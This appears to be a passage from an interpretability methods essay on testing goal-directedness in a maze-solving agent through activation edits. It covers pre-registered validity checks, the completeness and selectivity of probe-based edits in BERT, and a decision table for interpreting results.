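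This result is a worst case, because the agent can have any model of the world that fits its training, however strange. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the observer sees only behavior, and they study changes to the environment. An experimenter who edits activations can read the agent's map and may know that it treats different parts of the world separately, which rules out many of the strange models. The result shows that knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict what it will do in new states, but not that agents usually behave unpredictably in them.

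An agent's world model matters more when its goal is distant. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent capable of achieving long-horizon goals must have learned a highly accurate model of its environment, even if it often fails to achieve them. The proof gives no useful guarantee about the models of agents that optimize only for immediate outcomes. If an edit slightly damages the agent's internal map, its first step at a junction may therefore be a fairer test of its goal than the whole journey to B.

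Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure depends on how the researcher models the agent. For example, in a maze without cheese, wandering at random pursues cheese as well as anything else does, and a stone that wanted cheese would behave like any other stone. This is a good objection to a single score for how goal-directed a system is. It matters less for a test that specifies in advance where the agent should go, as long as the experimenter doesn't claim to have separated "heads for cheese" from "heads for something yellow" without testing the difference.

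The case for requiring the goal to survive an edit is strong if the agent still represents B, has an accurate map and can follow a corridor, but weak if any of these is missing. Testing a range of edit strengths, as in the invented example earlier, can show which situation applies. If the agent stops going to B but can still do everything else, the failure is evidence that it doesn't have the goal, unless the edit damaged its record of B. If it loses its other abilities at the same time, the failure reflects a general breakdown.

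### Preventing "the state was broken" from excusing every failure

An experimenter who likes a hypothesis can always find something unusual in an edited state with thousands of activations and use it to dismiss a failed test. To prevent this, they should choose the validity checks before the test and apply them to successes as well as failures.

Checking only the failed tests for broken states can make an agent without the goal appear to have it. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 tests on such an agent, with a 60 percent chance of a broken state and the same invented rates as before. The agent goes to B in 20 tests and fails in 80, and 48 of the failures come from broken states. Discarding only those 48 raises the success rate from 20 percent to 38 percent (20 of 52). If the experimenter also discards the 12 successes from broken states, 8 successes remain in 40 tests, and the rate is 20 percent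 again.

A subtler mistake is to count the failure twice. In the example, the failure raises the probability that the state was broken from 60 to 73 percent, and the 39 percent probability of the goal already accounts for this increase. If the experimenter redoes the calculation starting from 73 percent, the probability of the goal rises to 43 percent. Repeating this would eventually bring it back to 50 percent, its value before the failure.

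For checks set in advance, an experimenter can use two quantities from *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024). *Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed the target fact. For a change from one value to another, it is the probability that a separate validation probe assigns to the new value. *Selectivity* measures how little the edit changed the validation probe's reading of a fact that the edit should have left alone. Both range from 0 to 1. Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on different data from the probes used to design the edits. They also balanced that data to make the two facts independent, because otherwise a probe for one fact could partly rely on the other.

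The tested edits changed whether BERT, a language model from Google, represented the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. They were meant to preserve the grammatical number of another noun near the verb. The table gives the results for three methods at the last layer, each at the strength that best balanced the two quantities.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| AlterRep, which moves the state across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 |
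| FGSM, which follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP, which tries to erase the fact | 0.33 | 0.78 |

No method was reliable at every layer. Gradient methods had the best balance in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, so an experimenter should test the methods in a pilot study at the layer they plan to edit before choosing one.

The gradient methods changed BERT's choice of verb most at strengths beyond the best balance, where the edit did more damage to the other noun's number. A larger change in behavior therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better edit. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the general problem that, when a powerful edit causes collateral damage, it is hard to tell whether the behavior changed because of the target fact or the damage.

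The validation probes are never trained on edited states. Canby and colleagues think this may explain the low completeness of INLP, since no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Because a probe may misread a very unnatural state in either direction, passing the checks makes a broken state less likely but does not rule it out.

Before the final test, the experimenter should write down:

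- which mazes count, based on where the unedited agent goes
- the acceptable range for each probe's reading, at the edited layer and later ones
- the lowest acceptable score on the corridor test
- how much a success may depend on abnormal activity in later units
- what result would count against the goal

The ranges can come from real mazes with the reward at B. If each check rejects the most extreme 5 percent of natural states, four independent checks will together reject about 19 percent of them, and adding more checks will raise that share. The limits should not depend on whether the edited agent reached B.

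Loosening a check after seeing the results can also excuse failures. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal on each decoded map, the maps accounted for more of the agent's moves. They see this as a sign that the agent plans with an uncertain map, which may be true. But each extra position also makes it easier for a wrong move to count as right, so researchers should fix the number of positions before running a goal test. Similarly, "It pursues the reward only in small mazes" is a fair hypothesis if it comes from unedited runs, but it needs a new test if it comes from the failures themselves.

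A trial that fails a check is void, so it doesn't change the probability that the network has the goal. The experimenter should report how many trials were void and how many of those were successes. If one design after another gives mostly void trials, the hypothesis remains untested, and its supporters can't claim that it has survived testing.

In the decision table, the first row that matches the observations applies.

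| Observation | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The unedited agent ignores real rewards at B in every kind of maze but travels competently elsewhere | Evidence that the goal is absent, whatever happens after the edit | Test the rival target |
| The unedited agent ignores a real reward at B in this kind of maze but not in others | The goal doesn't seem to apply in this context | Repeat the edit in mazes where the agent goes to real rewards |
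| After the edit, later probes read A or disagree | Void, because the edit did not fully take hold | Look for more copies of the location |
| Later probes read B, but the record of the walls or the agent's position has changed | Void, because the edit damaged other facts | Use a more selective edit |
| The record is correct, but the agent fails the corridor test | Void, because the agent can't act well in this state | Use a weaker or more natural edit |
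| All the checks on the state pass and the agent goes to B, but only through abnormal activity in later units | The success doesn't count as evidence for the goal | Redesign the edit without using the agent's behavior |
| All the checks pass and the agent goes to B through ordinary activity | Evidence that the agent heads for wherever it represents the reward | Repeat in new mazes and with a different kind of edit |
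| All the checks pass and the agent doesn't go to B | Evidence that the agent doesn't rely on this record to find the reward | Run the positive controls, then look for an undiscovered copy or a different target that accompanies the reward |
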